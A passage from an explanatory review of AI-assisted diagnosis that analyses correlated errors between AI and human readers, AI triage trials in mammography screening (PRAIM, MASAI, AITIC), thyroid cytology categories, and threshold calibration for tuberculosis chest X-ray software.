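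A radiologist and a model share errors too. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* compared them on mammograms from 454 patients with cancer in the second breast. Only the AI found 66 of the cancers, only the radiologists found 38, and both missed 145. If their errors were independent, both would have missed only about 85. An any-positive rule would therefore find 68% of the cancers, rather than the 81% expected with independent errors. That is still more than either reader finds alone, and AI and people do seem to have partly different weaknesses. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, the cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for those that people missed, but the study covered only 26 cancers, chosen because AI and people had disagreed.

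*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for what correlation costs. If the correlation between any two votes is γ, then n voters are worth about

n / [1 + (n − 1)γ]

independent ones, judged by how much their share of positive votes varies. However many voters there are, this never exceeds 1/γ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.6 between the errors of different models and 0.9 between repeated runs of one model. The task was estimating quantities, so the figures for diagnosis may differ. At 0.6, four voters are worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number is worth more than 1.7. At 0.9 the limit is 1.1, so running the same model again is a poor way to break a tie.

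Buying AI systems from several companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent either. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven commercial systems 32 real cases, mostly in orthopaedics, that doctors had picked because they expected AI to find them hard. All seven systems failed 11 of the cases. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong answer, so a majority vote would have been wrong. Such shared errors would be less common on ordinary cases, but hospitals most want a second opinion on hard ones.

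Voters can also become less independent by talking to each other. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a language model answer medical exam questions, read a summary of all three analyses, and vote again. With one model on US exam questions, the share of questions with a unanimous vote rose from 81% to 97%, but the share with a unanimous wrong vote rose from 8% to 15%. A unanimous final vote was right 90% of the time if the first vote had also been unanimous, and 59% of the time if the first vote had been split two to one.

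The discussion failed because the dissenter usually adopted the majority's answer, whether or not its own was right. Across the models and question sets, a dissenter with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using the votes cast before any discussion to decide which patients to defer.

### Double reading and the consensus conference

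Many European breast screening programmes already work in this order. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if they disagree, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Germany, even one suspicious reading triggers a conference, which both readers and a head radiologist attend. Of 461,818 women, 11.8% went to a conference and 4.2% were recalled.

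Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in the Norwegian programme, where a third radiologist joins if the first two can't agree. The first two initially disagreed about 7.4% of the women. After conferences, radiologists recalled 8,810 of these women and found 697 cancers, about 13 recalls per cancer. They did not recall the other 27,008, of whom 340 were diagnosed with breast cancer within about two years.

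By these figures, calling every split negative would have missed 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found, or 23%. Recalling every split would have added 27,008 recalls and found at most 340 more cancers, or about 79 recalls per extra cancer. The true yield would have been lower, since some of those tumours were probably not yet visible. The conference therefore directed the tests to a group with a much higher yield, but it took up radiologists' time.

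About 2.9% of women with a split reading also had cancer found at that screen or within the next two years, compared with 1.2% of all the women. Radiologists rarely flag a healthy woman, so one suspicious reading outweighs one normal reading. Women whom a conference had dismissed still had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer, compared with women whose readings were both normal. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening dismissed women again after one year instead of two, as a compromise between clearing them and testing them at once.

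How strict a conference should be is a matter of judgement. The Norwegian conferences recalled 25% of women with split readings. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) reports that conferences at a screening unit in Northern Ireland recalled 312 of 815 such women (38%) and found 40 cancers.

### "Suspicious" as a result in its own right

Some tests have a separate category for doubtful results. Pathologists classify cells from a thyroid lump with the Bethesda system, whose six categories include benign (II), suspicious for malignancy (V) and malignant (VI). "Suspicious" means the cells strongly suggest cancer but lack the features needed to confirm it. Results in categories III and IV are even less certain, and often lead to molecular tests or to surgery that removes half the thyroid for diagnosis.

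Merging "suspicious" results with a neighbouring category hides differences in patients' risk of cancer. Suppose 2% of 800 patients with benign results have cancer, as do 70% of 100 patients with suspicious results and 97% of 100 patients with malignant results. Merging the suspicious results with the benign ones raises the cancer rate among patients with negative results from 2% to 9.6% and sends home 70 more people with cancer. Merging them with the malignant ones lowers the cancer rate among patients with positive results from 97% to 83.5% and leads to treatment for 30 more people who don't have cancer.

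The second merger could still be right, depending on the next test. With the costs from the running example, the upper threshold is 90% if a perfect test is available and 44% if only the weaker test is. A patient at 70% should therefore have the perfect test if it is available, and otherwise should be treated immediately. A hospital can make this choice only if the report keeps "suspicious" separate.

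An AI that reads the cells can undo the separation by labelling suspicious samples malignant or benign. In *An early evaluation of MedSigLIP in thyroid cytology*, Poyrazer and Erten (2026) tested four image models on 1,804 samples, 541 of them suspicious. The models labelled 16.5% to 20.9% of the suspicious samples malignant and 2.8% to 4.3% benign. Patients whose suspicious samples are labelled benign are probably in more danger, since that label could end the investigation. The dataset contained no samples from categories III and IV, which are the hardest to classify.

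### Letting the AI settle uncertain mammograms

Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested two ways to combine a radiologist's opinion with an AI's. Four radiologists read mammograms and could mark a case as uncertain. Under one rule, the AI decided the uncertain cases. Under the other, called the union, the more serious of the two opinions was used, except that a radiologist's firm "normal" overruled the AI.

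| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 67.3% | 87.3% | 18.9% |
| AI decides uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% | 15.9% |
| Union | 83.9% | 81.5% | 25.8% |

The study's abstract pairs a sensitivity of 83.9% with a specificity of 91.1%, but no rule achieved both. The union found many more cancers and recalled many more women. Letting the AI decide mainly reduced false alarms. Its gain in sensitivity over the radiologists alone was not statistically significant on this way of counting uncertain cases, and radiologists who simply saw the AI's result before deciding also reached 70.5%. (Counted another way, the radiologists' unaided sensitivity was only 54.8%, which makes the gain look much larger.)

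The design makes it hard to apply either result to screening. A fifth of the 600 cases had cancer, compared with about 6 in 1,000 women in the German programme. If the union performed the same there, it would recall about 19% of women, and fewer than 3% of those would have cancer. The four radiologists had only two to five years' experience with mammograms, so the AI had more room to help. Ahmadinejad and colleagues also left out cases that expert radiologists had originally classed as "probably benign", which removed many of the doubtful cases the rules are meant for. They calculated the results from recorded scores, so no radiologist worked under either rule.

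The study also didn't compare the AI's decision with what radiologists usually do when they are unsure. One of the two labels counted as uncertain means the assessment is incomplete and the woman needs more imaging. The other calls for a follow-up scan within months. In both cases the new images add information, whereas the AI judged the same mammogram that had left the radiologist unsure.

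## What happened in breast screening when AI decided which mammograms need more reading?

Researchers have tested deferral on more patients in breast screening than in almost any other field. Two radiologists read every mammogram in most European programmes, although more than 99 in 100 women have no cancer, so an AI score that picked out the mammograms needing less attention could save a lot of work. But a rule based on such a score can cut readings and still increase recalls. A reading takes a radiologist about a minute, and the woman never notices it. A recall brings her back for more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, so the burden of further tests comes from recalls.

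### Decision referral in simulation

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed a deferral band for German mammograms. Software decides the clear cases and a radiologist reads the rest, which they called decision referral. They set the band's two thresholds on past mammograms so that 97% of cancers scored above the lower one and 98% of normal mammograms scored below the upper one. They then applied both thresholds to 82,851 mammograms from two other screening sites.

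A single radiologist had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 93.4%. The software alone, with one threshold, was worse on both (84.6% and 91.3%). Compared with the radiologist, decision referral raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, and the software correctly labelled 63% of mammograms normal without a radiologist reading them. The combination worked because the software was more accurate than the radiologists on the mammograms it scored with confidence, even though it was less accurate overall. Thresholds that kept 99% of cancers above the lower one, and only 95% of normal mammograms below the upper one, raised sensitivity to 93.3% but cut specificity to 91.0% and the share correctly labelled normal to 44.5%.

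These gains are over a single radiologist, but two radiologists read each mammogram in German screening. Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found and left out interval cancers. Double reading therefore has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the extra 2.6 percentage points come from cancers that the other radiologist had found. The simulation also can't show whether the software would have caught a cancer that both radiologists missed. Leibig and colleagues assumed that radiologists would accept every suggestion the software made. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the study.

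### Why interval cancers are the test of safety

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, ran a later version of Vara's software on about a million Norwegian mammograms, with data that did include interval cancers. Two radiologists had read every mammogram. Screening had found 5,977 cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 1,812 within two years of a screen that had found nothing. The study gives the number of each that would fall in an unread group of a given size, and the last column below follows from its counts:

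| Mammograms left unread | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Further mammograms unread per further screen-detected cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring 50% | 21 | 342 | 24,200 |
| Lowest-scoring 70% | 107 | 625 | 2,400 |
| Lowest-scoring 80% | 200 | 838 | 1,100 |
| Lowest-scoring 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 460 |

The lowest-scoring 70% of mammograms contained 1.5 screen-detected cancers per 10,000, but about 10 cancers per 10,000 including interval cancers. Radiologists had also missed the 625 interval cancers, which made up most of the total, so leaving the group unread would have lowered the programme's sensitivity only from 76.7% to 75.3%. Some of the 625 tumours were probably too small to see at the time of the screen, or not there yet, but they were more dangerous than the screen-detected ones. Among the invasive cancers in this group, the median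 diameter was 16 mm for interval cancers and 10 mm for screen-detected ones, and 39% of the interval cancers were of the highest grade, compared with 17% of the screen-detected ones.

The number of cancers found at screening is a poor measure of safety, because a programme can raise it by finding slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, while the fast-growing ones still appear between rounds. And if nobody reads a mammogram, a cancer it shows goes unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or comes to her next screen. The better test is to screen two comparable groups of women under different rules, follow both, and compare their interval cancers. Even this misses some harm, since a cancer overlooked at one screen and found at the next doesn't count as an interval cancer.

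### PRAIM: a "normal" tag, with every mammogram still read

German clinics used a weaker form of decision referral in routine screening in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women by Eisemann and colleagues. Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal, but two radiologists still read them. If a radiologist using the AI viewer judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms to be normal, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

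After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the others. To adjust for this, Eisemann and colleagues weighted the data by the AI's result and by which radiologists had read the mammogram. Before adjustment, the recall rate was higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000), and the detection rates were closer together than after it (6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000). Other adjustments gave similar results, but random assignment would have avoided the problem.

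Recalls prompted by the safety net found cancer far more often than recalls of mammograms the AI had tagged normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers, or fewer than 3 recalls per cancer. Among the mammograms tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists made 1,905 recalls and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls per cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls would have been 15% lower. Like the 2022 simulation, this calculation counts only cancers that screening found. The study had not followed the women for long enough to report interval cancers.

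Radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged mammograms in the AI group and 2.3 per 10,000 in the control group. Those in the AI group may have found fewer because they looked less carefully after seeing the tag, which would make them a weaker safeguard than one would expect from their number. But radiologists recalled women with tagged mammograms about as often in both groups, and with only 20 and 25 cancers found, respectively, the difference could be due to chance.

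### MASAI: one reader instead of two

MASAI, a Swedish trial, provides the strongest evidence because it assigned women at random and followed them for interval cancers. In the AI group, Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reports that one radiologist read mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on suspicious regions. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

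About 90% of mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That gives about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which fits the 44% fall in readings reported in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The trial's main result was an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report this result for the 105,934 women in the trial in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

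The trial aimed to show non-inferiority, which means ruling out that the new method is worse by more than a chosen margin. The margin was 20%, so the whole confidence interval had to lie below 1.20, and it narrowly did. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so they don't prove a reduction, which would require the whole interval to lie below 1.00. The detection figures in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* imply 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need more than a million women for an 80% chance of proving it.

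The margin allowed a 20% increase in interval cancers, or about 3.5 more per 10,000 women, in return for about 8,800 fewer readings. The trial's designers were therefore prepared to call the new method acceptable with up to one extra interval cancer for about every 2,500 readings saved.

Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of screen-detected cancers divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers (338 of 420 with AI, 262 of 355 without). It clearly rose, although interval cancers didn't clearly fall, because the AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4%, so most of the gain comes from extra cancers found at screening. Some of these might otherwise have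 been found at the next round or never. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In an earlier analysis of part of the trial, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, so the large reduction in readings came with little change in further testing.

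MASAI changed two things at once. Most mammograms were read by one radiologist instead of two, and radiologists saw the AI's marks on the most suspicious ones. Removing the second reader may have caused some cancers to be missed, while the marks helped radiologists find a larger number of others. If so, a programme that kept both readers and added the marks would find even more cancers, but it would lose the 44% saving in screen readings.

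### AITIC: no reader for low-risk mammograms

The Spanish AITIC trial went further and left low-risk mammograms unread. Elías-Cabot and colleagues reported it in *Nature Medicine* as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). They assessed the mammograms of 31,301 women under two strategies in parallel. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the AI strategy, low-risk mammograms counted as normal without a reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to OncoDaily's summary of the paper, "low risk" meant a Transpara score of 1 to 7.

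The AI strategy needed 63.6% fewer readings. It found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), raising detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000. It also recalled 14.8% more women (9.0% to 20.6%), so it failed the trial's test of non-inferiority on recalls, which allowed an increase of 5%. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, wrongly reports that it passed.)

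The extra recalls may still be worthwhile despite the failed test. OncoDaily's figures imply about 1,500 recalls and 198 cancers under the standard strategy, and about 1,720 recalls and 228 cancers under the AI strategy. The AI strategy therefore led to roughly 220 more recalls and found 30 more cancers, or about 7 recalls per extra cancer, which is close to the standard strategy's ratio. A larger worry is that it found 35% more carcinomas in situ, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would, but only 10% more invasive cancers.

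The standard strategy found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. In 13 of these cases, radiologists missed the cancer when they read the mammogram with AI support. The other 11 women had low-risk scores, so under the AI strategy nobody would have looked at their mammograms. They got a diagnosis only because the trial also had radiologists read every mammogram.

The AI strategy left 19,917 mammograms unread, so 11 cancers is a rate of 5.5 per 10,000, or about one for every 1,800 women cleared. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 10 per 10,000. The count also leaves out any cancer that both the AI and double reading missed, so the rate is a lower bound on the share of cleared women who had cancer. If interval cancers were as common among these women as among the lowest-scoring 70% in Norway, there would be about 17 more cancers, bringing the rate to roughly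 14 per 10,000. This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups had different software and different thresholds.

Only a trial that assigns each woman to one strategy or the other can measure how many interval cancers the AI strategy leads to. In this study, each woman was screened under both strategies, so a cancer that the AI cleared but the standard readers caught could not become an interval cancer, however long the women were followed.

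Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, although these women made up less than half the trial. The fall in readings for each type of imaging implies a rate of about 10 cancers per 10,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations and 2 per 10,000 cleared ordinary mammograms. The gain in detection occurred only with ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but a programme that uses both types should check whether one threshold suits both.

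### One remaining reader or none

If every mammogram must have at least one reader, AI can cut the number of readings by at most half compared with double reading. Larger reductions require leaving some mammograms unread. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations, which estimated that triage could cut readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. The estimate was retrospective, and the 2.7% covers only cancers that radiologists had already found.

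In France, a second radiologist reads only the mammograms that the first has called normal or benign. A 2026 French study applied AI to 55,589 screening mammograms to see which of them could skip this second reading. Murphy reports in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* that the AI rated 76.6% as low risk, and that 183 additional recalls led to 12 cancer diagnoses, only one of them in the low-risk group. Murphy attributes the recalls to the AI, but given the study's design they more likely came from the second readers. If so, the second radiologists found one cancer among about 42,600 low-risk mammograms, and one per 1,200 or so among the others.

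Dropping the second reading of the low-risk mammograms therefore appears to miss very few cancers, far fewer than dropping both readings did in Córdoba. The French figure is again a lower bound, since it leaves out cancers that both radiologists missed. A MedPath registry entry for what appears to be the same study lists a planned two-year follow-up, which could reveal those cancers.

A single reader can also miss cancers. Hovda and colleagues report that, of the 107 screen-detected cancers in the lowest-scoring 70% of mammograms in Norway, 40 were scored "negative" by one radiologist and "probably benign" by the other. If only one of the two had read each mammogram, at least 20 of the 107 cancers would have been scored negative on average. But a single reader would still have flagged many cancers that would have been missed if nobody had read those mammograms.

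In AITIC, giving each low-risk mammogram one reader would have reduced the saving in readings from 64% to 32%. Each additional cancer found would have required at least 1,800 extra readings, or about 30 hours of a radiologist's time at a minute per reading. Some programmes would consider that worthwhile, but others don't have enough radiologists to do it.

Gommers told ecancer that MASAI does not support replacing health professionals with AI, because its method still needs at least one human reader. Companies are nevertheless moving towards screening without a human reader. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 announcement by Vara of what the company calls the first European certification for autonomous AI in breast screening. MASAI's interval cancer result is not evidence for that use, since a radiologist read every mammogram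 in the trial.

### Routing by uncertainty instead of risk

In both MASAI and AITIC, radiologists gave more attention to mammograms with higher AI scores. Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands instead assigned more reading to mammograms on which the AI was unsure. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes their 2025 study of 41,469 past examinations. When the AI was certain, a low probability of cancer meant a normal result and a high probability meant recall. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms.

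| Study | Lowest scores | Middle scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibig and colleagues (simulation) | Nobody | One radiologist | Nobody: flagged by AI |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists | Two radiologists | Two radiologists, with a safety-net alert |
| MASAI | One radiologist | One radiologist | Two radiologists |
| AITIC | Nobody | Two radiologists | Two radiologists |
| Verboom and colleagues (simulation) | Nobody, if the AI is certain | Two radiologists | Nobody, if the AI is certain: recalled by AI |

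The best uncertainty measure was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region. With two labels, an entropy rule works much like an ordinary deferral band, which sends cases with middling scores to human readers. It differs from routing by risk mainly at the highest scores, where a mammogram with an obvious tumour gets the most readers in MASAI but none under the Dutch rule.

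Radiologists therefore see quite different patients in AITIC and in the Dutch data. In AITIC, 21 per 1,000 of the women whose mammograms went to radiologists had a cancer that the trial found, against 0.55 per 1,000 of those cleared. In the Dutch data, the cancer rate was 8.6 per 1,000 when the AI was uncertain and 9.8 per 1,000 when it was certain. The AI's AUC was 0.87 on the uncertain cases and 0.96 on the certain ones, so its uncertainty separated hard cases from easy ones but did not separate women with cancer from those without it.

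Verboom and colleagues set the thresholds on half the data and tested them on the other half. Radiologists would have read 61.9% of the examinations. Recalls (23.6 against 23.9 per 1,000) and cancers found (6.6 against 6.7 per 1,000) were nearly the same as with double reading. The whole dataset contained only 34 interval cancers, about 17 in each half, far too few to test safety. The simulation also couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they knew they were seeing only mammograms the AI had classified with low confidence.

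Under this rule, the AI alone would have made 19% of the recalls. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. That would add very little work, because those recalls make up less than 0.5% of examinations. Having a radiologist read the mammograms that the AI clears would add back much more of the work the AI saves, but the AI's mistakes in that group are missed cancers.

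### Readings saved against recalls added

Reading a mammogram is quick, so even a large cut in the number of readings may free little time. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) estimate that radiologists at Norway's breast centres spend 6.5 person-years a year reading screening mammograms, or 9% of their work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years.

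Recalls take much longer, about an hour of a radiologist's time each. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind calculate that if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, recall work would grow from 6.2 to 10.8 person-years, an increase larger than the time AI had saved. On their figures, the saving would disappear at about 4.9%.

By the same time estimates, the AI strategy in AITIC saved roughly 660 hours by avoiding about 39,800 readings at a minute each, but added about 220 recalls, which would take 220 hours at an hour each. Extra recalls would then use up about a third of the time saved, though the true share is probably lower because tomosynthesis takes longer to read. This counts only radiologists' time, and saving it doesn't make up for the worry and further tests that recalled women without cancer went through.

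Simulations are a poor guide to how many recalls to expect. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, 11 of them retrospective, and found that triage reduced recalls by 11%. But when a simulation leaves low-scoring mammograms unread and reuses the radiologists' recorded decisions on the rest, recalls can only fall. Recalls rose in AITIC, where radiologists read the remaining mammograms with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, however, reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme cut recalls by about 20% and readings by a third. To know its test burden, a programme will have to measure recalls while its own radiologists use the AI.

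## How does the trade-off work when the next step is a laboratory test, a scan or a biopsy?

In breast screening, deferral usually means that another person reads the same image. In tuberculosis screening, memory clinics and skin-cancer referral, a deferred patient can go on to a different test, which has its own costs, harms and errors.

### Sputum tests for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes use software that scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease, usually from 0 to 1. People who score above a threshold cough up sputum, and a laboratory checks it for the bacteria's DNA, usually with a test called Xpert. According to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a copy of a World Health Organization (WHO) notice, everyone who screens positive should have a confirmatory test before treatment, so there is no upper threshold above which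 people skip the test.

In Uganda, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people with a product called qXR. For most of the study they asked everyone who scored 0.1 or more for sputum, although the manufacturer recommends a threshold of 0.5. Their counts show how much testing each range of scores requires:

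| Score | Sputum tests | Positive | Tests per case found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 1,148 | 272 | 4 |
| 0.5 to 0.89 | 1,482 | 55 | 27 |
| 0.3 to 0.49 | 1,245 | 27 | 46 |
| 0.1 to 0.29 | 3,342 | 28 | 119 |
| Below 0.1 (43,886 people) | None | Unknown | 333 to 1,000, if 0.3% to 0.1% are positive |

A threshold of 0.5 requires about 8 tests for each case found. Lowering it to 0.1 finds 55 more cases but requires 4,587 more tests, or about 83 for each additional case.

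Nobody tested the people who scored below 0.1, so the number of missed cases is an assumption. Sung and colleagues assume that 0.1% of them, or about 44 people, would have tested positive. Sensitivity is then 79.1% at a threshold of 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.1. If the rate is 0.3%, the software missed about 132 people, and sensitivity drops to 65.6% and 74.5%. The higher rate is probably too pessimistic, since it would mean people with nearly normal X-rays have tuberculosis as often as the average Ugandan. But 83% of participants scored below 0.1, so even a small mistake about their risk changes the sensitivity estimates a lot.

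Sung and colleagues also chose thresholds by yield, using the score at which 2% of people test positive, so that finding one more case takes 50 tests. That score was 0.47 for men under 40 but 0.89 for women aged 40 and over. Tuberculosis was about four times as common in men, and older people have more lung abnormalities with other causes. Using separate thresholds by age and sex raised sensitivity from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, consider this gain small in practice. However, separate thresholds take very little extra effort, because the programme already knows everyone's age and sex.

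Chen and colleagues also give figures for two qXR thresholds in a Philippine project. A threshold of 0.5 avoided 24.9% of sputum tests and missed 4.4% of cases, while one of 0.68 avoided 41.9% of the tests and missed 10.0% of the cases. These are also estimates, since most people with low scores had no sputum test.

### Why each programme needs its own threshold

WHO advises programmes to calibrate the threshold for each software product, setting and population. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* adds that screening the public and assessing patients at a clinic may need different thresholds. Fewer than 5% of people in a typical screening population have tuberculosis, compared with 10% to 20% of people who come to a clinic with symptoms. Screening also often finds the disease at an earlier stage.

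The scores of different products aren't on a common scale. Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, ran 12 products on the same X-rays from 774 South Africans. Among the 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis, the median score was 0.95 with JF CXR-2 and 0.46 with ChestEye. At a threshold of 0.5, ChestEye would miss more than half of the cases. It still ranked patients reasonably well (its AUC was between 0.8 and 0.9) and would find many more cases at a lower threshold.

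An update to one product can change the scale too. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions on X-rays from 2,708 people in Vietnam, 280 of whom had tuberculosis:

| Version and threshold | People sent for a sputum test | Cases found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 1,568 | 253 | 45.8% |
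| New version, 0.217 | 2,138 | 270 | 23.1% |
| New version, 0.480 | 1,633 | 253 | 43.2% |

A programme that installed the update and kept its threshold would do 570 more tests and find 17 more cases, or about 34 tests per extra case. That yield is reasonable, and a laboratory with spare capacity might prefer it, but a busy one could be overwhelmed by a change that nobody chose. Nearly everyone in this collection had an X-ray that a radiologist found suspicious, so the specificity and the number of tests per case would be different in the general public. Scores can also shift downwards. In *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, the threshold that matched radiologists' sensitivity was 64 out of 100 with version 6 of CAD4TB and 58 with version 7.

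The most rigorous way to calibrate is to test a large sample of local people, including those with low scores, before relying on the software. Many programmes can't afford this. The Stop TB Partnership's *Implementation Guide of Computer Aided Detection (CAD)* also lists cheaper strategies, down to one it calls "set and forget".

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a screening team in Manila set its threshold according to the laboratory's capacity. The laboratory could test 30 samples a day from people referred by the software, CAD4TB, and the team screened up to 87 people a day, so it could refer at most 35% of them. The team ran CAD4TB on 641 old X-rays, found that a threshold of about 27 would refer 35%, and started slightly lower, at 25. Two weeks later it was referring 37.5% and raised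 the threshold to 28. Eight months after that, it raised the threshold to 32.

At a threshold of 28, the programme did 323 tests and found 49 cases per 1,000 people screened. At 32, it did 243 tests and found 42 cases. If the threshold explains the whole difference, the last increase gave up one case for every 12 tests saved, whereas Sung and colleagues were willing to do 50 tests to find a case. The two groups came for screening in different months, and chance could account for much of the gap. Still, 12 tests per case is low enough that a programme in this position should look hard at buying more laboratory capacity before it raises the threshold. (The Manila team did buy two more testing machines during the project.)

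### When every positive must pass two tests

In tuberculosis screening, a patient is diagnosed only if both the X-ray score and the sputum test are positive. The overall sensitivity is therefore a product:

overall sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

Here s₁ is the sensitivity of one test among all ill patients, and s₂ is the sensitivity of the other test among the ill patients whom the first detects. The order of the tests doesn't matter for the calculation.

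The South African data give a value for the sputum test. Of the 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis, 197 had a clearly positive Xpert result and another 21 had a "trace" result, so the test detected 218, or 84.5%. Sung and colleagues measured the sensitivity of qXR among people with a positive Xpert result, which is exactly what s₂ requires. At a threshold of 0.1, the overall sensitivity is

0.845 × 0.899 = 0.760

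Of 1,000 people with tuberculosis, the sequence finds 760. It misses 155 because their sputum test would be negative at any threshold, and 85 because their X-ray score is too low. At a threshold of 0.5, the product is 0.668, and the number missed because of their score rises to 177. Lowering the threshold to zero would still leave 155 people undiagnosed. (The two sensitivities come from different countries, so the total is only a rough guide.)

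Some people also miss the second test. About 10% of the Ugandans whom the team asked for sputum didn't provide any. If they had tuberculosis as often as the others, overall sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would fall to about 68%.

Multiplying two sensitivities, each measured among all ill patients, gives the sensitivity of the sequence only when the tests make independent errors. If each test misses 10 of 100 ill patients and the errors are independent, the sequence finds 81. If both tests miss the same 10 people, it finds 90. Shared misses are therefore less harmful here than when one positive result is enough, because the second test mostly misses patients whom the first has already missed.

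A second test rules out fewer false alarms when it tends to flag the same healthy people as the first. If each test wrongly flags 10% of 1,000 healthy people, 10 people are flagged by both when the errors are independent, but 100 are when both tests flag the same people.

In tuberculosis, the chest X-ray and the sputum test share some false negatives and some false positives. People with few bacteria in their sputum are harder to detect with either test. Old tuberculosis leaves scars that look like active disease on an X-ray. Chen and colleagues found that qXR, at a threshold score of 0.5, had a specificity of 87.3% in people who had never had tuberculosis but only 37.3% in those who had. Codlin and colleagues point out that the sputum test can also give a false positive years after successful treatment. The sputum test is therefore least able to correct the X-ray's errors in some of the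 people the X-ray is most likely to flag wrongly.

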